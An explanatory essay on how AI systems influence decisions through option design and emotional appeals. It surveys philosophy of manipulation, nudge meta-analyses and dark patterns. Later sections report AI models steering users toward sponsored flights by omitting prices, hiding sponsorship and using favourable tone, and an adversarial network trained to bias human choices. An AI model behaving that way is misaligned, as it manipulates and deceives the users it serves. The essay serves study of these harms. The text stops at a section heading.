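# Choice architecture and emotional manipulation as separate channels of AI influence

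## Options, emotions and reasons as routes of influence

An AI system that talks with people, recommends things to them or carries out tasks for them can influence their decisions by arranging the options they see, affecting their emotions, or giving them reasons and information. Each of these is a channel, a route by which influence reaches a decision. Philosophers and AI researchers often discuss the first two together as "manipulation", although they work differently and much of both is harmless.

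Suppose a customer asks an assistant to help cancel a photo-storage subscription. One assistant shows a list with "pause my plan" at the top and puts cancelling four steps away. A second says it will be sad to lose the customer after so many years. A third points out that the customer has already paid up to March and that cancelling today deletes the photos at once. Any of these responses might keep the customer subscribed.

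The list with "pause" at the top is an example of choice architecture, the design of the setting in which someone chooses. This includes which options appear, their order, the default (what happens if the person does nothing) and how much effort is required. The menu is the set of options shown at the moment of choice. The behavioural economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the word "nudge" for a feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Their familiar example is a cafeteria where people reach for whatever is closest, which *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) also discusses. Putting "pause" first is a nudge. The four extra steps fit the definition less clearly, because effort is a kind of disincentive. Sunstein uses "sludge" for friction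 that someone adds on purpose to discourage a choice. A dark pattern is a design that steers users against their own interests or intentions, and it probably affected a person who came to cancel but left with a paused plan.

The sad reply works on affect, a broad word for emotions, moods and feelings of attachment. It becomes emotional manipulation if it provokes or exploits affect to bypass or override the person's judgement. One sentence of regret may not do this.

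The reminder about March and the photos is rational persuasion, which is influence by relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can assess. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines it in much the same way and excludes arguments in a language or jargon that the audience cannot follow. The facts also have to be true. If the service actually keeps photos for ninety days after a cancellation, the third assistant has deceived the customer, even though its tone is calm.

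### Philosophical accounts of the distinction

Much of the early thinking about these routes comes from medical ethics, because doctors need a patient's free consent. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, written with Nancy King, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) divided manipulation into manipulation of options, manipulation of information and psychological manipulation. They placed all three between rational persuasion and coercion (influence by threats that the person cannot resist). In one of their cases, which resembles that of the sad assistant, a doctor makes clear that refusing a drug will cause upset. The patient takes it for the sake of the relationship, still unconvinced that it is the best course.

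Their headings correspond well to options, emotions and information, but they cover too much. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, objects that on this scheme a professor manipulates the class by offering extra credit for attending a lecture, and someone manipulates a partner by flattering them at the end of a hard day. A category that broad gives little help in deciding which sets of options or which appeals are objectionable.

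Joseph Raz distinguished coercion, which interferes with a person's options, from manipulation, which "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). By this distinction, removing an option falls under coercion and a guilt trip under manipulation. Most choice architecture doesn't fit neatly into either category, since a default or a reordered list removes no options but still changes what people pick. If such a nudge is objectionable on Raz's terms, it must be because of how it affects the person's way of deciding.

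The same awkwardness appears in research that tests AI models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites Raz among others in distinguishing manipulation from coercion, which restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which alters the choice architecture. But the paper builds on a framework by El-Sayed and colleagues that lists altering the choice environment as a mechanism of persuasion.

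Changing someone's options can be a legitimate way to influence them. Susser and colleagues imagine a car dealership manager who wants the sales team to work late. The manager can argue that shoppers stay out later in summer, so commissions will rise, which changes how the staff understand their options. Or the manager can offer overtime pay, which changes the options themselves. Both count as persuasion here, because both are open and leave the decision to the staff. Holding a gun to someone's head also changes their options, but it is coercion.

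One person can manipulate another purely by rearranging the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Joel Rudinow's example of a malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. The malingerer pretends to be suicidal and fools a police officer, who requests an admission. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules compel her to agree. The malingerer changed the officer's beliefs but only the psychiatrist's circumstances. Few real tactics use just one of these routes. Emotional blackmail, for example, works on the target's feelings but also makes one of the options worse.

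In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, as Susser and colleagues summarise it, a manipulator moves three psychological levers, belief, desire and emotion, away from their ideal settings. A belief should be true, a desire should aim at something the person has reason to want, and an emotion should suit the situation. Guilt about leaving a photo service probably doesn't suit the situation, since the customer owes the company nothing beyond the fee. If the assistant doesn't feel what its sentence expresses, the guilt may also rest on a false belief.

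Noggle's theory also includes an ideal for attention, which people fall short of when they focus too much on something less relevant. A large "pause" button beside a small grey "cancel" link draws attention to pausing, even if it creates no false belief and stirs no feeling. The attention ideal doesn't cover the four steps if the assistant labels each of them clearly. Noggle's 2025 version of the theory might cover them, because it adds choosing against one's own better judgement to the mistakes a manipulator can induce, and a customer who gives up at step three makes that mistake.

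Blumenthal-Barby proposes classifying these influences by how they affect reasoning, instead of using the word "manipulation". Reason-bypassing influences, such as defaults, framing, the arrangement of the environment and subconscious cues, bypass a person's reasoning and often their awareness. Reason-countering influences, such as social pressure, induced feelings and appeals to desire, work against a person's reasoning, usually while the person notices. Of all these accounts, this one comes closest to the distinction between choice architecture and emotional influence.

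Blumenthal-Barby admits that the scheme is rough. The same tactic can count as bypassing in one context and countering in another. Someone who reads that 86% of people wear seat belts may buckle up without thinking, whereas an employee whose boss announces a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers feels the pressure. Emotions also don't always conflict with what a person has reasoned out. The scheme has a separate category for omitting options or information, which would cover an assistant that never shows a "cancel" option.

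### Whether manipulation must be hidden

Susser and colleagues think all of this misses what is distinctive about manipulation. They define it as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally shapes another person's decision without that person being aware of it or easily able to become aware of it. Manipulators usually exploit weaknesses and target individuals, but Susser and colleagues consider hiddenness the only strictly necessary condition.

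They defend this with two cases about a martini lover who ought not to drink. In the first, friends openly parade fine martinis in front of the drinker, who gives in. The friends have tempted the drinker but not manipulated them, because the drinker knew what was going on and could weigh it. In the second, friends who know that the drinker worries about weight quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, and the drinker stays sober. This is manipulation, even though the decision is better by the drinker's own standards. The same test applies to nudges. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets pass because anyone can work out why they are there and roughly how they work.

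Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the condition that manipulation must be hidden. A clear counterexample comes from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She knows what he is doing, but she feels terribly guilty and cancels. Klenk adds online cases, including one about Zaire, a marketing expert who keeps seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She recognises the profit motive behind them but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

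The view that manipulation must be successfully hidden also faces an objection that does not rely on intuitions about cases. It implies that a car salesperson's appeal to a buyer's pride stops being manipulative once the buyer sees through it. Klenk rejects this because whether an act is manipulative should depend on what the manipulator does. On the hiddenness view, victims who could have spotted the trick also seem to share the blame, and governments may be tempted to educate the public when they ought to restrain the perpetrators.

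Susser and colleagues can answer part of this. They grant that manipulation in the strict sense, like deception, requires success, so they turn to "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A company whose hidden trick fails on one alert customer is still engaging in such a practice. The open guilt trip is harder for them to explain. They answer that Janice either could not resist, in which case her father coerced her, or could resist and did not, in which case bad reasons moved her. It is quite a stretch to call the father's pleading coercion. The second reading describes what happened well enough, but it gives no independent reason not to call it manipulation.

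Klenk defines manipulation by carelessness rather than hiddenness. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the chosen method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so. By this definition, parents and well-meaning designers of nudges often manipulate. Klenk accepts this because the definition leaves open whether a given case is wrong.

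The dispute matters for AI because the definition of manipulation partly determines which channel counts as manipulative. If the test is whether the influence is hidden, a default that nobody notices counts, but a chatbot that pleads openly does not. A test based on pressure, which fits the case of the doctor and the patient, covers the pleading but hardly applies to the default.

A separate difficulty is whether manipulation requires intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out variations of content, interface and notifications and keeps whichever raise engagement. It could end up with designs that everyone would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone intends it to be hidden, so their account would have trouble with this case. One possible answer is to attribute the manipulation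 to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

### Why neither channel is manipulative in itself

Every menu has some order. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate, and even a surgeon who gives both must give one first. Some defenders of nudging conclude that deliberately choosing a frame cannot be manipulative, because some frame is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers will inevitably bump into one another, but that does not excuse a job candidate who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door just as it closes. The unavoidability argument shows only that listing "pause" before "cancel" in a menu does not by itself prove manipulation.

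Appealing to people's feelings is not suspect in itself. Fear of a real danger can be a good guide, and vivid pictures of what smoking does are not obviously manipulative, even when they teach the viewer nothing new. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks people to imagine how an action would feel to the person it affects. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that good deliberation includes relevant emotional information. If a customer is alarmed to learn that cancelling a subscription will delete ten years of photos, and this is true, the alarm is appropriate.

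To tell good emotional appeals and menus from bad ones, Blumenthal-Barby suggests asking whether each influence significantly blocks or burdens options, whether the person knows about it and how it works, and what the person's attitude to it is or would be. The relationship also matters, because it affects what the person can reasonably expect from the influencer. A customer who has asked an assistant for help with cancelling can reasonably expect to get it, and that expectation counts against the four steps more than the order of any list does.

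### Process harm and outcome harm

Influence can cause process harm, which comes from how a person is influenced, and outcome harm, which comes from what the person then believes or does. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, to the person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking, and that rational persuasion involves none. Both can lead to outcome harm. In their example for rational persuasion, an AI system gives someone sound reasons to eat a healthier diet, and the person then develops an eating disorder.

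In the subscription case, a customer manipulated into staying by the sad reply suffers process harm at once, and also outcome harm if they then pay months of fees for a service that nobody uses. A customer who stays because of the honest reminder about March and later regrets it suffers only outcome harm. For Akbulut and colleagues, outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and the resulting change is against the person's interests. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) recognize that online manipulation can cost people money, but they regard the damage to autonomy as the deeper harm.

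Some argue for counting process harm separately because manipulation can seem wrong even when it benefits its target. This is why critics of paternalistic nudges are not satisfied by evidence that the nudges help. The claim that process harm is always present is more open to dispute. Blumenthal-Barby argues that influence which bypasses or counters reasoning need not damage autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further and points out that a manipulator normally relies on the target to make a choice, so the target can still choose. Defenders of the autonomy view reply that people who have false beliefs or are under pressure are less able to reach ends they have freely chosen. If Buss is right, the objection to the four steps and the sad reply has to rest much more on how they leave the customer worse off.

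## How much nudges and dark patterns change choices

How much the four cancellation steps harm customers depends on how many give up and keep paying. Behavioural scientists have run hundreds of experiments on questions like this, nearly always with a fixed design shown to everyone. The results are more disputed than the well-known success stories suggest.

### How the main tools work

Defaults are probably the most familiar tool. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, trace their effect to ease, endorsement and endowment. Ease means that keeping the default takes no work. Endorsement means that people read the preselected option as advice from whoever designed the form. Endowment means that they come to see the default as something they already have, so switching feels like a loss, which most people mind more than they enjoy an equal gain.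 All three probably operate when an employer enrols new staff in a pension unless they object. In an American case that Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) cite in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, automatic enrolment raised participation among new hires from 49% to 86%.

Order matters because people often start at the top of a list and stop at the first acceptable option. If someone reads the list aloud, the last items may gain instead, because they are freshest in memory. Framing changes only how an option is described. For example, a surgeon can describe the same operation by its survival rate or its death rate. Patients are far more likely to consent when they hear the survival rate, presumably because the death rate makes them think about dying.

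An anchor is a number people see before they make their own judgement. A crossed-out price of $200 makes $120 look cheap, even if nobody ever paid $200. People seem to start from the anchor and adjust too little, or to think of reasons it might be about right.

A decoy is an option that hardly anyone picks but that makes another option look better. Dan Ariely's *Predictably Irrational* (2008) gives the standard example, a set of subscription offers from The Economist. Ariely offered 100 students the web edition for $59, the print edition for $125, or both together, also for $125. Nobody took print alone, 16 took the web edition and 84 took the bundle. When Ariely removed the print-only offer, 68 took the web edition and only 32 the bundle. The print-only offer had given students an easy comparison that favored the bundle, which added the web edition for the same price. Decoys may be less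 effective when options are not laid out so simply, though. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found that the effect mostly disappeared when people saw or tried the products instead of comparing numbers.

Added effort deters people because they put things off, lose track, or decide that the result isn't worth the trouble. Removing effort also changes choices. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites a review of healthy-eating studies in which making healthy food easier to reach had a larger effect than nutrition labels or attractive graphics.

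### The dispute over average effects

In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of d = 0.43. This is the difference between the nudged and comparison groups, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. If half of people would choose an option without a nudge, an effect of this size raises the share to roughly two thirds.

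In July 2022 two other teams argued that publication bias had produced most of this effect. Journals prefer positive results, and researchers often don't write up the rest. A small study reaches statistical significance only if its estimated effect is large, so the small studies that get published tend to report large effects. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, averaged over many statistical models of this bias. Some of the models estimate how much more likely a significant result is to be published, and others use the tendency of less precise studies to report larger effects. The average effect fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they kept only the most precise estimate from each study.

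The paper's title claimed more than its result supported. In the main analysis, the data fitted an average effect of zero and an average effect above zero about equally well. In the analysis of the most precise estimates, the data were about three times more likely if there was a real effect. In a later *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, the team said it would now write "No Overall Evidence". The evidence against an average effect was much stronger for nudges that only supply or reword information, where the data were about 34 times more likely if the average effect was zero.

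Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three corrections and got average effects of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They put more weight on the spread, estimating that 95% of true effects lie between −0.92 and 1.08. By that estimate, some nudges work very well and others seriously backfire.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges the correction models, which assume that true effects follow a bell curve. About 91% of the published estimates are positive, so a curve centred near zero implies that a great many negative results were never published. But the published data would look much the same if nudges rarely backfire, most do almost nothing and a few do a lot. The models can't distinguish between these two situations, which is a serious objection to using them to conclude that the average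 effect is zero.

Replication Index also calculates that the positive true effects average 0.44 under one model and 0.26 under the other. These averages mostly reflect how widely the models estimate effects to vary. The positive half of any bell curve centred on zero averages about 0.8 standard deviations, so the models' estimated standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3 would give 0.40 and 0.24 even if the average effect were zero. The figures do support a narrower point, which Maier and colleagues also made, that some nudges can work even if the average effect is zero.

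It is also unclear what the average measures. One of the pooled studies served larger portions in a cafeteria on some days, and customers ate more. Its effect size in the data is 3.08, largely because everyone who finished the dish got the same score, which left little variation to divide the difference by. The effect on calories eaten over the whole meal was about 0.80.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) drew on every trial that two nudge units, teams that apply behavioural science to public services, had run in the United States, so no results were missing on the government side. In 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 8%. In a comparison set of 26 academic trials, the average was 8.7 points, or 33%. The 8.7-point average is shaky, since *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022)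 showed that it drops to 6.4 points when one questionable paper is left out.

In DellaVigna and Linos's model, selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap. The median academic nudge reached 484 people and the median government one 10,006. According to the working-paper version, an academic trial of typical size could reliably detect only effects above about 6 points, so statistically significant results were bound to be large. Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest. Academics more often met people face to face or redesigned the choice, whereas the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

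The 1.4-point figure is probably too low for choice architecture as a whole. Government units can rarely change defaults, and DellaVigna and Linos excluded the one trial that changed one. Most of the remaining trials tested simpler wording, reminders or comparisons with other people. Much of this barely changes the available options and would count as information under the division into options, emotions and reasons.

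More recent syntheses have not settled the matter, but they mostly point to small averages:

- Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, report an average of 0.23 for preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to their analysis before they see the data.
- Hu and colleagues (2025), whose results *Emotion Beyond Bias* summarises, combined fourteen meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. Their average was 0.27. One correction for publication bias left it at 0.29, while another, aimed at the inflated effects of small studies, cut it to 0.004.
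- Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, drew on 269 meta-analyses and saw the average fall from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. They included financial incentives and training in decision skills, so this isn't an estimate for nudges alone.
- Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, found an average of about zero for climate-related behaviour after correction.

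The same data give an estimate of 0.29 or 0.004, depending on which correction is used. A typical nudge, chosen without testing, probably has little effect.

### The case for defaults

Nudges that change how a choice is structured appear to have larger effects than nudges that change what people read about the options. In Maier and colleagues' reanalysis, the estimated effect for the "structure" category, which includes defaults, falls from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 with the most precise estimates. The evidence that the category's average effect differs from zero is still inconclusive, but the estimate for information nudges falls to 0.00 in both versions. Hu and colleagues also estimate a larger effect for structure (0.40) than for information (0.23), although that difference could be due to chance.

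Defaults on their own have a larger effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants and found an effect of 0.68 on average. In yes-or-no choices, making "yes" the default raised the share of people choosing it by about 27 percentage points. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant and two were significantly negative. The usual check for missing studies suggested, if anything, that large effects had gone unpublished, but the team cautions that its tests for bias can be misleading when results vary this much. More than half of the participants came from one dataset.

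Even Szaszi, Higney and colleagues exempt defaults from their scepticism. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* describes a review of 78 attempts to get diners to eat less meat, in which only the 12 that changed the default worked. Twelve is a small number, but the contrast with the other 66 suggests that defaults matter.

The famous organ-donation figures are weaker evidence than they look. Sign-up rates are in the high nineties (percent) in countries that presume consent and far lower in countries that ask people to opt in, but presumed consent counts silence as a yes, so the comparison mostly shows how few people object.

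Defaults can also fail. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues describe a colonoscopy programme that mailed people a ready-made appointment. Attendance was well below the 63% among people who had to book their own. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found that a default's advantage shrinks when people have longer to decide. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had stronger effects in consumer choices than in environmental ones, and when they worked as advice or as the status quo. If much of a default's effect comes from implied advice, the same default should be harder to resist from a trusted source than from a stranger.

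According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review by De Ridder and colleagues (2022) concluded that people respond to nudges to a similar degree whether or not the nudges are disclosed, and whether or not they are thinking carefully, but that it matters whether they already wanted the option. The finding on disclosure counts somewhat against the view that manipulation works by staying hidden. The finding on existing preferences might also seem reassuring about dark patterns, which by definition push people towards things they don't want.

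### Dark patterns on shopping sites and in experiments

Dark patterns are common and can be very effective. In *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Arunesh Mathur and colleagues used an automated browser to collect the text of about 53,000 product pages from about 11,000 shopping sites. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of the sites, about 11%. These included items slipped into the basket, subscriptions that were hard to cancel, and messages about scarcity. On 183 sites the messages were deceptive. They also identified 22 companies that sold such features ready-made to retailers. Because the method relied on text, it would have missed tricks of colour or layout, so 11% is probably too low. The study measured how common dark patterns are, not how well they work.

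Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested how well dark patterns work in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They offered nearly 2,000 American adults a data-protection plan of doubtful value, free at first and then billed monthly. With a neutral choice between accepting and declining, 11.3% signed up. A mild design preselected the "recommended" answer and made people go through another screen to refuse, and 25.8% signed up. An aggressive design added more screens, forced waits and a confusingly worded question, and 41.9% signed up. Raising the monthly price made little difference.

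The aggressive design made people angry, and more of them abandoned the survey. The mild design more than doubled sign-ups without a comparable backlash, and it worked significantly better on people with less education. Mild designs are therefore more attractive to a company that cares about its reputation, and less educated customers bear more of the harm.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested tactics separately and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective, while loaded language and claims about what other people had chosen were less so. Obstruction is also common outside shopping. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) mentions services that make users confirm a deletion by email or allow it only from a desktop computer.

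The gain of 14 percentage points from a mild dark pattern is ten times the average gain in the government trials, but the two aren't directly comparable. Luguri and Strahilevitz combined several tactics in one design and tested them in a survey. The government units also weren't trying to confuse people or wear them down.

### From fixed designs to designs that adapt

In these experiments, everyone in a given condition saw the same design. A system that adapts the menu to each user could drop the versions that fail, so the average effect of an untested nudge is a poor guide to what such a system might achieve. DellaVigna and Linos similarly point out that governments can test several versions in a trial and adopt the best one. On this view, the wide spread of effects means that whoever does the testing has more to gain from it.

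It is unclear how much could be gained by tailoring nudges to individuals, because the meta-analyses report variation between studies. A pension default and a salad label differ in so many ways that comparing their effects reveals little about how differently two people would respond to the same default. The education result in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment is direct evidence that people differ, but it concerns one broad trait and one product.

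Learning what works on a particular person is also hard. The government trials typically needed about 10,000 people per version to detect an effect of 0.8 points, and one person makes decisions such as cancelling a subscription too rarely to provide that much data. A system would have to pool data from similar users, look for much larger effects, or learn from frequent signals such as clicks, which may be a poor guide to the decisions that matter. If it also counted complaints as failures, it might well settle on mild designs like those that more than doubled sign-ups without making people angry.

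## How AI systems select and arrange options

When someone asks an assistant to find a flight to Lisbon on Friday, the assistant puts together a new menu for that request, whereas the designers of an ordinary website fix most of the layout in advance. The assistant builds the menu in roughly six steps, and the user normally sees only the result.

### From a request to a menu

The assistant first fetches candidates from a search engine, an airline's booking system or a tool server (a service that supplies AI models with data and functions). Its developer decides which of these sources it can reach, and commercial deals can influence that decision. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's partnership with the publisher Axel Springer, which aims to lead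 people who look for news in ChatGPT to the publisher's outlets. Sellers also have some influence because they write the listings that the assistant searches. Some tool servers send advertisements to AI agents, the subject of *Ads for Agents* (2026). If the assistant doesn't fetch a small airline's flights, a traveller who has never heard of the airline won't notice that they are missing.

The assistant then drops most of what it found. A booking site might list sixty flights, but a chat reply has room for three or four. The assistant bases some cuts on the request and others on guesses, such as that nobody wants to leave at five in the morning. The company running the assistant can add rules, such as leaving out airlines that pay no commission. The user could ask what is missing, but the answer would come from the same system, so an independent check requires searching elsewhere.

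Ranking is familiar from search engines, which put paid listings at the top. Yeung (2016) points out in *‘Hypernudge’* that people are free to look through all the results but rarely get past the first page or two. In a chat reply, users may not recognise the ranking, because it takes the form of a recommendation with a couple of alternatives. The developer can influence this ranking through training, the company deploying the model through its instructions, and sellers by wording their listings in ways that models favour.

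The assistant also has to describe the flights. It can call the same stopover "a short break in Madrid" or "a three-hour wait", and it can give the price in the first line or leave it out. This is only partly choice architecture, since a true statement about the stopover is information, while an enthusiastic one may influence the user's feelings. Users can check a price, but they can't easily tell whether the assistant would have been as enthusiastic about another airline.

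An AI system can also set a default. When an assistant asks "Shall I book the 9:40?", it replaces a menu of options with a yes-or-no question and a suggested answer. People notice the question, but few would think of it as a default.

Finally, some actions take less effort than others. Accepting the 9:40 flight takes one word, while booking the cheaper one may require leaving the chat and typing passport details into another site. The user notices the extra effort but can't tell whether it comes from a technical limitation or a commission.

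The way an AI system selects and arranges options can steer people without anyone planning it. In a study of AI shopping advice, Zac and Gal found that Amazon's search tends to favour best sellers, whereas chatbots shift attention towards established brands, which often cost more. This shift could simply reflect how often those brands appear in the text that models learn from.

### Menus that adapt to the person

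Yeung uses "hypernudge" for a nudge that a system keeps adjusting with data. A speed hump is an ordinary nudge that slows every car, including ambulances. Like the hump, Google Maps leaves drivers free to ignore it, but when they miss a turn, it recalculates the route from the car's position and current traffic. In Yeung's account, data flows in three directions. The system adjusts a person's options in response to what that person does, the designer gets data to store and reuse, and trends across the population change everyone's options.

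The population data helps with decisions that each person makes only rarely. Hypernudges also reach more people at once. A speed hump affects only a car or two at a time, whereas a platform can change its menu for millions. Yeung calls hypernudges extraordinarily powerful, but the argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how much better adjusting a design to each person works than a good fixed design.

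Susser's *Invisible Influence* (2019) uses the term "adaptive choice architectures" and asks what would happen if a cafeteria rearranged its food for every person who walked in. Websites and apps routinely rearrange options for each user. Susser thinks people overlook this because they stop paying attention to familiar tools, just as someone hammering a nail focuses on the nail and notices the hammer only when something goes wrong.

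Personalized menus also make it harder for people to work out how their options were chosen by comparing what they were shown. Two people in an ordinary cafeteria see the same shelves. If two travellers get different lists of flights, the difference may reflect their tastes, their apparent wealth or a sponsor's payment, and neither of them can tell which.

Susser's examples vary in how much they depend on adaptation. When the Garmin Connect fitness app detects that someone has walked less than usual, it shows a graph of the decline alongside "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which is an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. This is adaptive, because the advertisement arrives when the user has a reason to worry. In the other example, Uber used to show drivers a coloured map of demand with the exact extra pay in each area. In October 2015 it removed the figures but kept the colours, so drivers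 who had learned to follow the colours could keep doing so without knowing what they would earn. This design relies on the drivers' habits and needs no personal data.

### An adversary trained to steer choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) gave a clear early demonstration that a machine can learn to steer people's choices by changing their surroundings. In the main experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, if the choice paid off. Before each choice, an AI system decided which squares would pay, with the goal of making people prefer one particular square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it couldn't simply make that square pay more often.

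Training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too long, so the team used a neural network to simulate them. They first trained the network to predict a person's next choice, using data from 484 people who had played a version without an adversary. They then trained the adversary against this network, rewarding it whenever the network picked the target. During the real experiment, the network processed each person's choices and gave the adversary a running summary.

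The adversary learned to control which rewards people saw. It put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was likely to choose the target anyway. Some people tended to return to the target after getting nothing from the other square, so the adversary placed the other square's reward in the next round, where they would miss it. The 157 people who played chose the target 70% of the time, although the rewards were split evenly between the two squares.

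The strategy was specific to how people learn. When the team tested the adversary trained on human data on a standard learning algorithm, the algorithm chose the target only 55% of the time. When they tested an adversary trained on that algorithm on the simulated humans, the humans chose the target little more often, 58% of the time.

Two further experiments used the same method. In one, people had to press a key for common symbols and hold back for rare ones. An adversary that knew nothing about the individual player raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 by rearranging the rare symbols. In the other, people could invest money with a partner, who received three times the amount and chose how much to return. An adversary playing the partner and trained to maximise its own earnings paid back generously at first, then kept more and more. A second version, trained instead to equalise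 earnings, brought the two players' totals closer together.

Choosing between coloured squares is very different from choosing a flight. The players had only the rewards to reason about, and the adversary controlled the timing of rewards more than the options themselves. The 70% also doesn't show how much the adversary gained by adapting to each person, because it was compared with an even split and not with the best fixed schedule. But the adversary learned from records of ordinary behaviour, without practising against humans, and companies have plenty of such records.

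In most later experiments with chatbots, researchers have simply given the language model a written request to favour a product. Language models can follow such requests, so researchers don't have to train an adversary first.

### What models do with sponsored options

OpenAI has begun putting ads in ChatGPT, so assistants may increasingly have to choose between the user's interest and a sponsor's. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on this conflict. It derived seven kinds of conflict from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation, such as being truthful and relevant, and used flight booking for its main experiments.

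In the basic test, a user asked the model to recommend a flight, and it could offer either a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The company's instructions to the model suggested favoring the sponsor but did not require it. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Newer models have since replaced these and may behave differently.

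The models recommended the expensive flight an average of 64% of the time to users who seemed well off, compared with 49% for users who seemed poor. Step-by-step reasoning raised the rate for well-off users by about 17 points. It seemed to lower the rate for poorer users, but that change could have been due to chance.

To see what the models were weighing, Wu and colleagues stated the user's wealth and the commission in the prompt and fitted this formula:

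P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c₁ − c₂)/w + γ × r × c₂)

Here c₁ is the price of the ordinary flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The parameter α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, and β and γ are the weights on the user's extra cost and the company's commission. Because the formula divides the price difference by wealth, the same extra cost counts for less if the user is richer.

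Most models had a moderate or high α. They also responded more consistently to the user's cost than to the size of the commission. They seem to be following the company's suggestion, and softening it when the user would suffer, more than pursuing profit. Well-off users still pay nearly double for no added benefit. Even when the user could afford only the cheap flight, models recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

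A second experiment tested the later steps of the menu. The user named a flight and asked the model to book it. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative instead of just booking, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning did so about 94% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. The steering happened through selection and emphasis:

- **Tone:** Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably about 95% of the time. As the team assigned sponsors at random, an impartial description would have favoured it at most half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did this.
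- **Price:** Models that mentioned the sponsored flight left out its price 21% of the time on average, and the worst offenders were mostly older or weaker models.
- **Sponsorship:** Models failed to mention that the flight was sponsored 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, which did well on tone and price, kept quiet about the sponsorship nearly every time.

A model that steers users at one step may behave well at another, so a test of a single step could easily give the wrong impression.

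It is debatable whether these results show disloyalty or obedience. The company had asked for priority, and a human travel agent might well have complied. Wu and colleagues reply that the request left room to refuse, and the more user-friendly models did. Either way, the company does most of the steering, through instructions the user doesn't see.

Telling models to consider only the customer's interests had mixed results. Many shifted towards the customer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became more likely to recommend the sponsored flight, often doing so more than 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning became much less likely to recommend it, whichever side the prompt told it to take.

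Users are unlikely to detect advertising in a model's answers from a general drop in quality. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that when models inserted advertisements into their answers, performance fell by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

### How people respond to steered advice

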